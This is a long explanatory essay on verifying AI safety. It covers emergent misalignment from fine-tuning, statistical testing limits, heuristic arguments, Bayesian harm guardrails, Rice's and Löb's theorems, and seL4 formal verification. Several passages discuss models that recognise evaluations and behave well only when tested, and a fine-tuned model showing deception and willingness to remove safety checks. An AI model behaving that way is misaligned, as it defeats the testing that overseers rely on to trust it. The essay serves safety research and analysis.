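Evidence that the effect is unreliable gives Loosemore a better defence. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code twice each, and only two models became misaligned both times. The misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven runs where it occurred, they could have avoided it by stopping early and still kept at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is brittle and depends on seemingly minor properties of the training data.

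Nadaf's experiments also cast doubt on the comparison with the security course. In his smaller model, fine-tuning on insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, while fine-tuning on the same code in an educational setting produced them 4.5 to 8 per cent of the time.

But across all the models Schreiber and Goldstein tested, the effect was stronger in larger ones. The two they found consistently vulnerable each had more than 200 billion weights. If the weights acted like independent molecules in a gas, a larger model should have been harder to redirect.

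The models also don't seem to return to good behaviour on their own. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code, which might suggest a pull towards its original character. But in *An Emergent Mirage*, a similarly rapid recovery depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. Once the researchers made the lengths comparable, they could move the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. The models seem to follow their latest training more than they hold to their original motives.

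Language models differ somewhat from the AI Loosemore imagined, which people would raise from infancy, watching its motives as it grew, and whose elements would keep adjusting until they agreed. Such an AI might be more stable than a language model. But the experiments show that spreading motivation over a huge number of elements is not enough to make it stable, and Loosemore gave no way to measure whether a particular system had the independence he relied on.

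Some of the dependence may be measurable. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared the activations that different questions produced in a model before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to questions whose activations had been closer to those of the harmful training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also used a model's activations before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers would be.

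So engineers might be able to estimate in advance which behaviours will fail together, and replace the assumption of independence with a measurement. They would need more than one measurement, though. When Li and colleagues took the direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy of the same model trained on bad medical advice, the copy's behaviour got worse. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about the explanation, with some pointing to a hidden persona, others to the intentions that the data imply, and others to the training process.

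### Testing and the rule of three

Engineers can also ignore how the system works and count its failures. Loosemore relied on something like this when he argued that an AI confused enough about happiness to put everyone on a dopamine drip would have failed much simpler tests long before, for example by writing a sonnet when asked to move a block.

Suppose a system fails with the same probability *p* in every case, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, this *p* is close to 3/*n*. This result, called the rule of three, gives an upper limit on *p* with 95 per cent confidence. The earlier figure of 300 million trials for a risk of one in a hundred million comes from this rule.

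If the purchasing program makes 3,000 test purchases without a mistake, its owner can conclude that it makes a mistake at most about once in 1,000 purchases. She doesn't need a theory of its design or access to its weights. The conclusion is about the program's observed behaviour, so it can cover effects on the world if she judges each purchase by its result in her house.

She does need the tests to resemble ordinary use. If 2 per cent of real purchases are of a kind that never appeared in testing, the program might get all of them wrong, and the limit rises from 0.1 per cent to about 2.1 per cent. The error rate can depend heavily on which questions are asked. Betley and colleagues found that the same model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 6 per cent of the time on another.

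She also has to recognise failures, which is hard for a property like alignment. Li and colleagues used an AI model to score how harmful the answers were, and its scores correlated with human scores at only about 0.6. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the measured rate of emergent misalignment changes substantially with the choice of judge or scoring threshold, even when the answers are the same.

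A system that can tell when someone is testing it creates a worse problem. *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, a reply by a writer who had worked on these questions for MIRI, accepts Loosemore's point that a badly confused AI would fail early. But an AI with different values from ours might understand what its testers want and provide it until they release it. The essay describes a person with no emotional empathy who was charming and socially successful, yet believed that people cried only as a tactic to win sympathy. The person's correct behaviour in ordinary company did not reveal this misunderstanding.

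There is now evidence of this danger in existing models. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though less well than people could.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of ordinary cases but never when it detects a test, and it detects 99 per cent of tests. It will fail about one test in 10,000, so it has a 74 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. If it does, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.1 per cent on its failure rate, which is a tenth of the true rate in ordinary cases. More tests of the same kind would eventually reveal some failures, but they would still underestimate the true rate by a factor of 100.

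Looking inside a model can sometimes reveal problems that a test misses. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating at coding tasks, it scored 0 per cent on their main test of misalignment. But the toxic persona feature was more active than in a comparison model, and other tests showed more deception and willingness to remove safety checks. In another experiment, the feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, while the main test still showed no misalignment. An engineer could use such a signal as a warning, but its absence would not extend the rule of three to cases that the tests had missed. Wang and colleagues also had the advantage of knowing what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

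### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, wants to use a network's weights to estimate how often the network will fail, without waiting for a failure. Its researchers call the method a heuristic argument. Unlike a proof, it does not have to exclude every exception. The researchers assume that quantities are unrelated until someone finds a connection between them, and then they revise the estimate.

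For example, a small network might take 100 random numbers as input and have 100 units in its middle layer. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, and this sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The unit outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The network adds up these outputs and divides by 10. The designers want to know how often the result will exceed 7, which they regard as dangerous.

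Each unit's output has a mean of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, and a variance of about 0.341. The mean of the network's output is 100 × 0.399 / 10, or 3.99. If the units are uncorrelated, the variance of the network's output is 100 × 0.341 / 100, or 0.341, and its standard deviation is 0.584. An output of 7 is about 5.2 standard deviations above the mean. If the network's output follows a bell curve, it exceeds 7 about once in 8 million cases. The designers would need 24 million tests without a failure to support the same figure by the rule of three.

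Suppose the designers examine the weights more closely and find a correlation of 0.1 between the weighted sums in any two units. When one unit passes on a large number, the others tend to as well. This adds about 0.026 to the variance of the total for each of 9,900 ordered pairs of units, and the standard deviation of the output rises to 1.70. An output of 7 is then less than 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, and the estimated risk rises by a factor of about 300,000, to about 4 per cent. The same thing happened with the thousand weak constraints, but here the designers could find the connection by reading the weights.

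The first estimate would have been wrong even if the units were unrelated. Their total doesn't follow a bell curve exactly, because no unit outputs a negative number. A more accurate calculation gives a risk of about one in 570,000, which is 14 times higher. A heuristic estimate therefore has no built-in margin of safety, and it can be too low whenever the network contains structure that it doesn't account for.

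*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the center that handles both kinds of correction automatically for a restricted class of networks. The method tracks the distribution of the activations from layer to layer using numbers called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. At each layer, the program calculates the new cumulants from the previous layer's cumulants and the weights, without running any inputs through the network.

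Wu and colleagues tested this on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each. For the same amount of computation, their estimates of the average output were more accurate than those from random sampling, in some cases with errors more than 100 times smaller. The advantage grew for rare events, which matter most for safety because sampling may never encounter them. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for networks of fixed depth and a small enough required error, the time their method needs to reach that error grows more slowly with the network's width than the time sampling needs.

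These networks are much simpler than a language model. They have about 330,000 weights, which the researchers drew at random and did not train. The inputs follow a bell curve, and the proofs cover only networks whose units apply a polynomial, which excludes the units used in the experiments. The proofs also bound only the average error over many random networks, so a particular network could be an exception. Training creates structure that random weights lack, and emergent misalignment suggests that some of this structure connects behaviours that people see as unrelated.

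A heuristic argument gives an estimate about the low-level computation, namely how often a number in the network will exceed a limit when the inputs follow a stated distribution. Wu and colleagues suggest the approach could suit board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments, where people can define both the inputs and the failures exactly. For an AI that talks to the public, nobody can write down the distribution of what people will say to it, or a formula whose value is high whenever an answer harms someone.

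### Bayesian bounds on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) proposes a guardrail that accounts for uncertainty about the world when estimating the probability of harm before each action, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The AI that proposes the action can be completely opaque.

The guardrail uses many hypotheses about how the world works. It assigns each one an initial probability and updates it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. Each hypothesis implies some probability that the proposed action will cause harm. Bengio and colleagues look for the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible, rather than simply averaging these probabilities of harm, because an unlikely hypothesis that predicts disaster may be the true one.

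Suppose the purchasing program is about to order a replacement part for the owner's gas boiler, and the guardrail weighs three hypotheses. There is a 95 per cent probability that the part fits perfectly, in which case the chance of an accident is one in 100,000. There is a 4.9 per cent probability that it fits badly, which raises the chance to one in 1,000, and a 0.1 per cent probability that it is for a different type of gas, which raises it to one in five. The average risk is about one in 3,900, which the owner might accept. A cautious guardrail would use the one-in-five risk instead and block the order.

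The guardrail needs a rule for when a hypothesis is too unlikely to count. Bengio and colleagues use a mathematical result about Bayesian updating. If the true hypothesis starts with probability *w*, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* its probability will never fall below *δw*, however much evidence arrives. The cases don't have to be independent or similar to one another, so this result requires much weaker assumptions than the rule of three. In the boiler example, suppose each hypothesis started with a probability of at least 2 per cent, and the owner chooses a *δ* of 1 per cent. The guardrail then has to count every hypothesis with a probability of at least 0.02 per cent, which still includes the hypothesis that the part is for another gas. If that hypothesis is true, there is at most a 1 per cent chance that the guardrail will ever drop it.

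This makes the guardrail excessively cautious. If two hypotheses start out equally likely and differ only in something nobody has observed, the evidence can't distinguish them, and the guardrail has to keep both. For almost any new kind of action, someone can describe a world that fits all the evidence so far but where the action does harm. The guardrail will block the action until somebody tests that possibility, perhaps with an experiment that carries the same risk. People can avoid this by giving far-fetched hypotheses a very low initial probability, but the lower that probability, the weaker the guarantee if one of them is true.

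For any realistic problem, the guardrail also can't list the hypotheses and update each one exactly. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to do the calculation in practice. If a neural network approximates the probabilities, the theorem no longer applies directly, and someone has to show that the approximation is accurate for the hypotheses that predict harm, for which the network may have the least data.

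The conclusion is about effects on the world, so it needs a definition of harm, which raises all the difficulties that Dalrymple and colleagues face. It also requires the guardrail's hypotheses to include the true one, or one that predicts harm at least as well. As with the owner's model of the tank, more evidence about those hypotheses does not reduce the risk from a danger nobody has thought of.

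## What the theorems of Rice and Löb rule out

Some critics of Friendly AI have tried to settle the dispute by logic alone. They rely mainly on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, which limits what any program can find out about other programs. MIRI's researchers ran into a different limit, on what a reasoning system can prove about its own reliability. That limit follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Neither theorem rules out proving an AI friendly.

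### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem builds on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program would eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that applies the predictor to its own code, then runs forever if it is predicted to stop and stops if it is predicted to run forever, so the prediction would be wrong either way.

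Rice extended this to behaviour, meaning which outputs a program gives for which inputs. His theorem concerns any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property. The proof is short:

1. Take a program that runs forever on every input and never produces anything. Suppose it lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property instead, since a procedure that decides one also decides the other.)
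2. Choose some program Q that has the property.
3. For any program M and input w, write a new program N. Whatever input N receives, it first runs M on w, ignores the result, and then does what Q would do.
4. If M stops on w, N behaves exactly like Q and has the property. If M never stops, N never produces anything and lacks the property.
5. A procedure that decided the property for every program would therefore reveal, when applied to N, whether M stops on w. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every M and w.

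The budget rule is a property of this kind. Suppose the purchasing program places orders within the budget by day but searches each night for an odd perfect number, which is an odd number equal to the sum of the smaller numbers that divide it. If it ever finds one, it places an order that exceeds the budget. Mathematicians have never found an odd perfect number or proved that there are none, so nobody can currently prove whether this program, given unlimited time and memory, would stay within the budget. Anyone with a general procedure for checking the budget rule could use it to find out whether an odd perfect number exists and to answer many other open questions in mathematics.

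### Choosing a program that people can check

Rice's theorem concerns a procedure that has to be right about every program. Fox (2024) points out in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem does not imply that people cannot decide the question for a particular program. The owner can refuse to buy software that searches for perfect numbers, or she can use it and add the budget check, which every order then has to pass. With the check in place, it is as easy as before to prove that spending never exceeds the budget, although it is still unknown whether an odd perfect number exists.

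Rice's theorem rules out a checker that correctly answers "yes" or "no" for every program, but it allows one that sometimes answers "don't know". Java's bytecode check works this way, rejecting some harmless programs because it can't verify that they are harmless.

Whether a program can be proved safe can depend on how it is written, even when its behaviour stays the same. Suppose an engineer replaces the search for perfect numbers with some other program M, which runs one step further each night, and the purchasing program overspends if and only if M stops. If M never stops, the purchasing program behaves exactly like an ordinary one that stays within its budget. Now suppose a fixed set of true axioms could prove the budget rule for every M that never stops. A computer could then run M while listing everything that follows from the axioms, and eventually either M would stop or a proof would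 appear that it never does. This would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. So for at least one M that never stops, the purchasing program is safe but the axioms can't prove it, although they can easily prove that the ordinary version is safe.

This supports Yudkowsky's reply to the objection from Rice's theorem, that engineers can choose designs they understand.

### The argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

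*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies the same reasoning to an AI far more intelligent than people. It describes a program that runs an arbitrary program T on an input I and then carries out an operation called HarmHumans. Running T in isolation hurts nobody, so the whole program harms people only if T stops. A procedure that could decide, for every program and input, whether the program will harm people would therefore solve the halting problem.

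To apply this to a superintelligent AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that the AI could simulate any other program and that its programming language would contain at least one operation that harms people. They concluded that nobody can compute whether the AI is safe to run.

The theorem is correct, but the conclusion does not follow for an AI that people design. People can prove limits on what a system can do even if it can run any program. A laptop with no network connection can run any program that fits in its memory, but none of those programs can send an email. In the imagined case, a cautious checker could reject every program that contains HarmHumans. Real programs have no such operation. An AI would do harm through ordinary orders, messages and movements, so a checker would need a definition of harm to recognise it. Writing that definition is the problem of specification, which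 is unrelated to the halting problem.

Alfonseca and colleagues considered formal verification but set it aside because it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains, while a superintelligence would use a general-purpose language and take the state of the world as its input. But people verify programs written in general-purpose languages, and the proof about the hot-water tank covered every command the AI could send. Alfonseca and colleagues also believed that any AI restricted enough for a proof would be too restricted to help with epidemics or poverty. That may be true, but it is a prediction about engineering, and they did not prove it.

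Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with busy beavers. Among simple computing machines with a given number of internal states that start on a blank tape and eventually stop, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols. In 2016 the five-state record holder was a machine found in 1989 that writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. About 40 other machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. Alfonseca and colleagues thought that judging a superintelligence would be harder still. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge completed a machine-checked proof that the 1989 machine is the five-state busy beaver. People had settled every five-state case, even though no program can determine for all machines whether they stop. This took decades, although each machine's complete rules fit on one line, and the six-state case is still open.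 Undecidability therefore doesn't rule out proofs about individual machines, but such proofs can be very hard to find when nobody designed the machine to be understood.

### Whether friendliness is a property of behaviour

Rice's theorem covers only properties of a program's input-output behaviour. Fox objects that the qualities people want from an AI also depend on how it computes its answers. A contained AI, for example, should not write secrets into memory that an outsider can read, even if it later erases them. A moral AI has to decide in time. Fox imagines a self-driving bus carrying 20 schoolchildren, with less than a second to choose between going over a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car. A program that makes the right choice after an hour has the same input-output behaviour as one that makes it at once, but its answer comes too late to be useful. He concludes that Rice's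 theorem does not apply to such qualities, so it remains open whether a general procedure could detect them.

He offers this partly as conjecture and accepts that a property of how a program works may be undecidable too. At least one such property, meeting the deadline, is undecidable. The purchasing program that runs M one step further each night makes every decision promptly, but it always stays within budget only if M never stops. A procedure that could tell whether any given program is always both prompt and within budget would therefore solve the halting problem. Fox is right that Rice's theorem alone does not prove this result, but the method used to prove the theorem does.

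Yudkowsky's proposed theorem, that an AI will always try to be friendly, is about the AI's design rather than its behaviour. Suppose one purchasing program searches for the order that best serves its owner, and another copies the same orders from an enormous table. They behave identically, but only the first has the search that the theorem describes. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't apply to friendliness defined by design, though this definition doesn't make friendliness any easier to detect in an arbitrary program. It does make friendliness easier to prove, because an engineer who knows where the search is can reason about it once instead of examining every entry in a table.

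### Rules of conduct for an agent

Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, models an agent that continually alternates between acting and observing its surroundings. A set of rules divides all possible histories of actions and observations into good and bad. He requires the rules to forbid something and to always leave the agent at least one good action. He derives from Rice's theorem that no general procedure can determine whether an agent always follows the rules.

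Jilk says it may still be possible to prove this about a particular agent. The proof is easy for an agent that never does anything. For a capable agent, he expects the work to be enormous, because someone has to repeat the proof whenever the code changes and, if the agent learns, make it cover everything the agent might observe. He suggests a separate "deontological governor" that lets an action through only if the rules permit it. Engineers would verify the governor once and leave it in place while the agent learned. The budget check is a small governor of this kind.

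If the rules allow an agent to build only successors that will also follow them, the governor has to judge whether arbitrary programs will do so, which it cannot always do. Jilk suggests requiring each successor to use the same governor, which limits the kinds of successor that are possible.

Jilk also criticised proofs about intentions. Suppose an agent contains a component whose only possible outputs are "choose a good action" and "choose a bad action", and its designers prove that it always outputs the first. They have proved that the agent's intentions are good, but the rest of the agent determines what it does. The proof would therefore have to cover the connection between the stated goal and the agent's outputs. The example does not refute Yudkowsky's proposal, which would cover the search that picks the actions. Jilk thought certainty about effects on the physical world was impossible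 because people have no complete model of the world.

### The 2026 theorem about self-modification

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) extends the argument to an AI that rewrites itself. He claims that no AI can be both truly general and provably safe permanently.

He first considers the reply that the halting problem does not strictly apply to real computers, because their memory is limited and someone could in principle check every state they can enter. He accepts this for a single fixed machine, but the check may take far too long. A memory of only 300 bits has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. He adds that a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 rules out any procedure that decides every question about what holds for all finite machines.

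For self-modification, he assumes a fixed rule that turns any program into its successor, and a property that counts as safety. His theorem needs three conditions:

- The successor's behaviour depends only on the current program's behaviour, and not on how the program is written.
- A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and its successor is unsafe too.
- The rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

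Under these conditions, no procedure can decide for every program whether the rule leaves its status, safe or unsafe, unchanged. The proof is valid and applies Rice's theorem to a new property, that of having a status that the rule leaves unchanged. The first condition makes this a property of behaviour, and the other two ensure that some programs have it and others lack it.

The first condition excludes the AI that Yudkowsky had in mind, which would read its own code and change it only with a proof that the change preserves its goal. Two programs can behave identically even when such a proof is possible for only one of them, so they could have different successors.

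Gumbau Mezquita then draws a stronger conclusion, that even when people know a system is safe now, no algorithm can decide whether its next version will be. This doesn't follow, and his own example contradicts it. In the example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the rule produces a successor that answers at most one input. All three conditions hold, but the successor is never safe, so a procedure that always answers "unsafe" is always right. The undecidable question in this example is whether the *current* program is safe, but the stronger conclusion is about cases where people already know that it is.

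Under some rules of self-modification, which designers can avoid, no procedure can decide for every safe program whether its successor is also safe. The change may switch on a routine that the program has never used, and what that routine does may depend on whether some other program halts.

Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that people can certify an AI's continuing safety only if its behaviour has stopped changing. The purchasing program is a counterexample if safety means keeping to the budget. Every night it could rewrite the routine that chooses items, and every day it could order different things, but one proof would cover all its versions as long as the rewriting can't change the budget check. He accepts that his theorem doesn't apply if designers restrict the changes an AI may make to itself, though he thinks such an AI is less general. He counts unrestricted self-modification as part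 of being general, so his conclusion is partly true by definition.

He also rejects having one AI supervise another. He argues that only a general AI could judge a general AI, so each supervisor would need its own supervisor. His argument may apply to a supervisor that has to work out for itself what the other system will do, but it doesn't apply to the short proof checkers that Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to use on proofs from untrusted AIs.

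His result about testing is sounder. If a checker tests only a finite number of cases and approves every system that passes them all, it will approve some system that fails on an untested case. This limit applies to tests of behaviour, but not to a checker that examines a proof about the code.

### Gödel's theorem and powerful AI

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proved in his doctoral thesis that very powerful prediction methods must be complex, and that mathematical analysis cannot discover the most powerful ones. The second result comes from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent set of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. Nintil's blog essay *On the possible futility of friendly AI research* suggests that a similar argument might rule out a provably friendly AI. It reports that Legg once thought he had a sketch of a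 proof of this impossibility, but the sketch turned out not to be solid.

One reader of the essay answered that a proof of safety could have the form "if this system is powerful, it is safe", which wouldn't require proving that the system is powerful.

### The Löbian obstacle

Löb's theorem matters when the AI itself has to write the proofs. Suppose the purchasing program places an order only if it can prove, from a fixed set of axioms T, that the order serves its owner. Before it hands over to a faster successor with the same rule and axioms, it must also prove that the successor's orders will serve the owner.

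Let A be the statement "ordering this boiler part serves the owner". The program can read the successor's code, so it knows that the successor will order the part only if T proves A. To conclude that the order would be a good one, it needs another step:

if T proves A, then A is true

It needs a faster successor largely because it can't work out in advance which orders to place, so it needs this step for every order the successor might place.

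Although the program already relies on T for everything it does, it can take the step from "T proves A" to A only for statements that T proves anyway. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T also proves A. If T proved the step for every statement, it would therefore prove every statement, including "0 = 1" and "spending the savings on ink serves the owner". The program must either refuse to hand over or use axioms that would let it justify anything. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff encountered this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, when they studied agents that approve successors like themselves.

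Löb's theorem follows from another of Gödel's results, that no consistent set of axioms of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves A, then A". Now add "A is false" to T. The enlarged set proves that T does not prove A, because otherwise A would be true. But if T does not prove A, then adding "A is false" cannot lead to a contradiction. So the enlarged set proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's result it must be inconsistent. Adding "A is false" to T therefore leads to a contradiction, so T proves A.

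The obstacle arises only when the successor's safety depends on the truth of whatever it will prove later. The program can hand over to a successor that contains the budget check without relying on the successor's reasoning. It only needs to prove that the check is there and that no order can bypass it. A goal such as serving the owner is harder because no short check on the outputs can substitute for it.

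### Partial remedies

One remedy is a descending chain of theories. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ with the added axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₈. After ten changes the agent reasons in T₀ and can't approve another successor in this way. Designers who expect a million changes can start at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, and the difference between that theory and the next one down probably wouldn't affect any ordinary decision, such as a purchase. But each generation has slightly weaker axioms than the last, which is odd for an AI that is meant to improve, and the designers have to choose the number of changes in advance. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to keep the chain from running out, but considered the underlying problem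 only partly solved. Jilk remarked that such remedies always limit what the agent or its successors can do.

Another remedy is to use probability instead of proof. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed that a system can assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities, and be almost completely accurate about itself. If it gives a statement a probability of 0.7, it can give probability 1 to the claim that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, or within any narrower range around 0.7, but not to the claim that it is exactly 0.7. Giving up exactness avoids the contradictions that complete accuracy would produce. But they proved only that such an assignment exists, and no program can compute it.

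Logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, can in principle run on a computer. A program that uses it treats its probabilities as prices in a betting market on mathematical statements, and keeps adjusting them so that nobody with a fast betting strategy can make unlimited profits from a limited stake. The program comes to trust its later self, in the sense that if it learns it will later give a statement a probability of 90 per cent, it gives the statement about 90 per cent now. However, this holds only in the long run, with no useful limit on its earlier mistakes, and the program is far too slow for practical use.

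Complete trust in a successor can also be a mistake. Yudkowsky described an agent whose only goal is that someone eventually presses a button. For the purchasing program, the goal might be to renew the owner's house insurance at some point. If tonight's version can prove that tomorrow's version will make sure the insurance is renewed, tonight's version has no reason to act. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way about the version after it, and the insurance never gets renewed. A solution to the Löbian obstacle has to allow enough trust for the agent to hand over, but not so much that every version leaves the work to the next.

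### Whether a real AI needs this proof

People trust their own reasoning without having proved that it is reliable. The reader who answered Nintil was confident that his laptop would not burst into flames, though nobody had proved it. He also thought that planes would keep flying even if the axioms of arithmetic contained a contradiction. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a critique of the Singularity Institute, adds that any real AI will deviate greatly from the mathematical theory behind it.

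Designers could also directly program the AI to accept any successor with the same goal, axioms and proof checker, without requiring it to prove that the axioms are sound. This would not bring back the accumulating risk that made Yudkowsky want proofs, because all the changes would still depend on the same axioms. But the AI could accept only successors of this form, much as with Jilk's governor, and could not work out for itself when a different form would be just as safe.

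The Löbian obstacle applies only when an AI has to justify its trust in its successors from the same axioms that they use. It does not rule out a friendly AI or a proof of friendliness, because human designers who write the proof can rely on arithmetic without deriving its reliability from arithmetic. Today's trained neural networks avoid the obstacle because they do not choose their actions or approve their successors by proof, but they also lack the guarantee that such proofs were meant to provide.

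Löb's theorem matters at the design level because the obstacle exists only for a system with explicit axioms, a goal and a rule for approving successors. Rice's theorem is about the step from a program's code to its outputs, and it rules out a single method that takes this step correctly for every program. It doesn't establish Loosemore's stronger claim that nobody could derive the overall behaviour of any working intelligence from the rules of its parts, because the theorem would still be true if every AI ever built came with an easy proof of how it would behave. Neither theorem is about people or the physical world, so neither affects whether a model of the world is accurate or a definition of harm is right.

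## Carrying a proof from design to machine code in ordinary software

Engineers have started from the machine instructions of several real programs and proved what each program as a whole will do, so Loosemore's local-global gap does not hold for all software. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers proved that its machine code does only what a description of its design allows. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the proof. It is a refinement proof, the kind that overflow made impossible for the purchasing program.

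### Matching the steps

The usual way to prove refinement is forward simulation. The engineer describes the design and the code as two machines, each with a set of states and a set of steps. She then defines a relation R, which specifies which states of the code represent which states of the design, and proves two things:

1. The starting states are related by R.
2. Whenever R relates a code state *s* to a design state *σ*, and the code can step from *s* to *s*′, the design permits a step from *σ* to some *σ*′ that R relates to *s*′.

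By induction, the design can then match every run of the code, however long. The design and the code may store their data differently, but their visible actions must be the same.

In the purchasing program, the design's state is the total spent, an integer T. The design permits an order at price *p* only if T + *p* is within the budget, and the order raises T by *p*. The code's state is the number in register A, and the obvious relation between the two states is that A equals T. Every step of the code matches the design until a sum passes 2,147,483,647 and the register overflows. A can then no longer equal T, and the code places the $2 million order that the design forbids.

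Choosing a different relation between A and T does not help. The engineer could let A represent T whenever the two differ by a multiple of 2³², and that relation would still hold after an overflow. But the order is a visible action, and no step in the design matches it.

She has to change the code instead. Rather than adding the price to the total, the program can compare the price with the money left, C − A, where C is the budget. Suppose prices are never negative and A starts between 0 and C. The subtraction cannot overflow, and any permitted order leaves the new total at most C, so the addition cannot overflow either. With $20 million of the $21 million budget spent, the program rejects the $2 million item because only $1 million is left. The repaired proof depends on the invariant that A stays between 0 and C. The developers of seL4 proved more than 150 invariants, which took about 80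 per cent of the effort in the first stage of the proof.

The engineer cannot write a relation like this for "the program buys only what the owner would want". Until someone defines the phrase formally, there is no set of permitted steps to compare with the code's steps. The owner could define it by a list of approved items, and the engineer could prove that the code buys only items on the list. If the owner then sells her printer and forgets to update the list, the program may still buy ink she no longer needs. Klein and colleagues accept the same limit for their kernel, saying that formal proof can never fully establish that they built the right system, because "the right system" is not a formal concept.

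### The seL4 kernel

A kernel has full control of the hardware, so an error in it can compromise every other program on the computer. The seL4 kernel is kept small by leaving most of an operating system's work to ordinary programs. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed it.

The proof connects four descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification describes the effect of each request a program can make, but not how the kernel produces it. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The third description is the C code, which programmers wrote by hand for speed, and the fourth is the binary, the machine code that the processor runs.

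People guided the proofs connecting the first three descriptions, and a program called Isabelle checked every step. For the last connection, an automatic tool translated each compiled function back into logic and compared it with the C. Refinement is transitive, so together these results show that the binary refines the abstract specification. They also imply that, if the assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, even when it runs malicious programs.

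Designing, writing and testing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Proving that the C code was correct took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into general tools and methods. The 2009 proof was 200,000 lines long. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take 6 person-years.

seL4's developers designed the kernel with the proof in mind. They avoided several features of C, kept interrupts off for most of the time the kernel runs, and split most requests into a checking phase and an action phase. Wilson recommended a similar approach for AI, but he wanted components that engineers could verify separately, whereas a microkernel's functions depend heavily on one another. The proof therefore counts against any version of the local-global gap that applies to all tightly connected systems. Loosemore could reply that seL4 is not complex in his sense because it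 does not learn or adapt.

The proof assumes that the hardware, the hand-written assembly code, the code that starts the kernel, and the management of the processor's caches all work correctly. It extends to the binary only on ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors, according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*. A separate proof shows that seL4 can prevent one program from learning another's secrets, but it doesn't cover secrets that leak through timing (seL4, *What the Proofs Assume*). In June 2026, the seL4 researcher Rob Sison was still describing obstacles to a proof about timing, in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*.

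Once the refinement proof existed, the developers could prove security properties of the abstract specification and carry them down to the code. One such property, integrity, means a program cannot change data without permission. Its proof took 7.4 person-months, and Klein and colleagues estimated that a direct proof about the C code would have taken at least ten times as long.

The intermediate descriptions may not be necessary in principle. *Scalability of Formal Methods* (Bishop, 2014) quotes a message from Michael Holloway, a NASA engineer, who argued that it is enough to justify three claims: the requirements ensure safety, the machine code meets them, and the machine behaves properly. Engineers add steps in between only because current methods are limited. For seL4, working at the design level made the security proofs practical, and refinement made them apply to the low-level computation.

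### Properties that refinement can lose

Refinement preserves rules such as "spending never exceeds the budget", because the code cannot do anything that the design forbids. But it does not always preserve secrecy. Suppose the design allows the purchasing program to order either of two equally good brands of ink. The code picks one brand if the last digit of the owner's bank PIN is even and the other if it is odd. The design permits either order, so the code refines the design, but the supplier can now learn whether the PIN's last digit is even or odd.

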